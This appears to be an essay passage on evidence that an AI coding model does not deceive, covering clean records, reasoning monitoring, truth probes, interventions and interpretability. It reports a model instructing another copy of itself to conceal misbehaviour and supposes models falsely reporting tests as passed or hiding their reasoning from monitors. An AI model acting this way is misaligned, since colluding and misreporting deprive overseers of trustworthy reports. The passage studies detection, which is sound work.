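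Even a clean record can be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. In one incident that OpenAI reported, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. To support such a claim, a developer has to explain why faults became rarer, for instance by showing that they also became rarer in situations the model's training didn't cover.

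A model's reasoning can reveal plans that its final reports leave out. METR had access to Sol's reasoning and approved of OpenAI's policy of not training against it, because such training could teach a model to keep its intentions out of what it writes. Finding deception in the reasoning is good evidence, but the value of finding none depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to deceive.

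A probe trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true might show more. Several researchers have trained such probes. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that these probes could fail on new kinds of statements, and argued that information counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and changed the activations to see whether the model's answers changed. For the coding model, a probe that indicates "failed" while the model writes "passed" would be a reason to investigate. But if the probe has worked only on short factual statements, the lack of a warning during a long coding job is little evidence that nothing is wrong.

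Intervening on the model adds evidence that observation can't provide. The developer could suppress the patterns linked to recognising tests, as Anthropic did, and run the jobs again. If false reports then appeared, the clean record had depended on those patterns. If none appeared, the value of the result would depend on how often the method exposes models that do deceive. If it exposes 60 per cent of them and never raises a false alarm, a clean result would reduce the chance that the model deceives from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. The developer could estimate that detection rate by training models to deceive and testing the method on them, but planted deception may be easier to find than deception that arose by accident.

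The most useful evidence would be an explanation of how the model writes its reports. If researchers could show that the word "passed" depends on the test record and on nothing else that varies between supervised and unsupervised jobs, they could predict what the model would report in untried jobs, though they would still have to check some of those predictions. Attribution graphs can't yet provide such an explanation, because each covers a single prompt and leaves some steps unexplained.

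Without an explanation of how the model writes its reports, the developer can support its claim only for conditions close to those it has tested. If it later lets the model remember things from one job to the next, any earlier result, including the probe's, might be out of date, and the developer would have to repeat all the tests. With an explanation, it could work out which results depend on memory and repeat only those tests.
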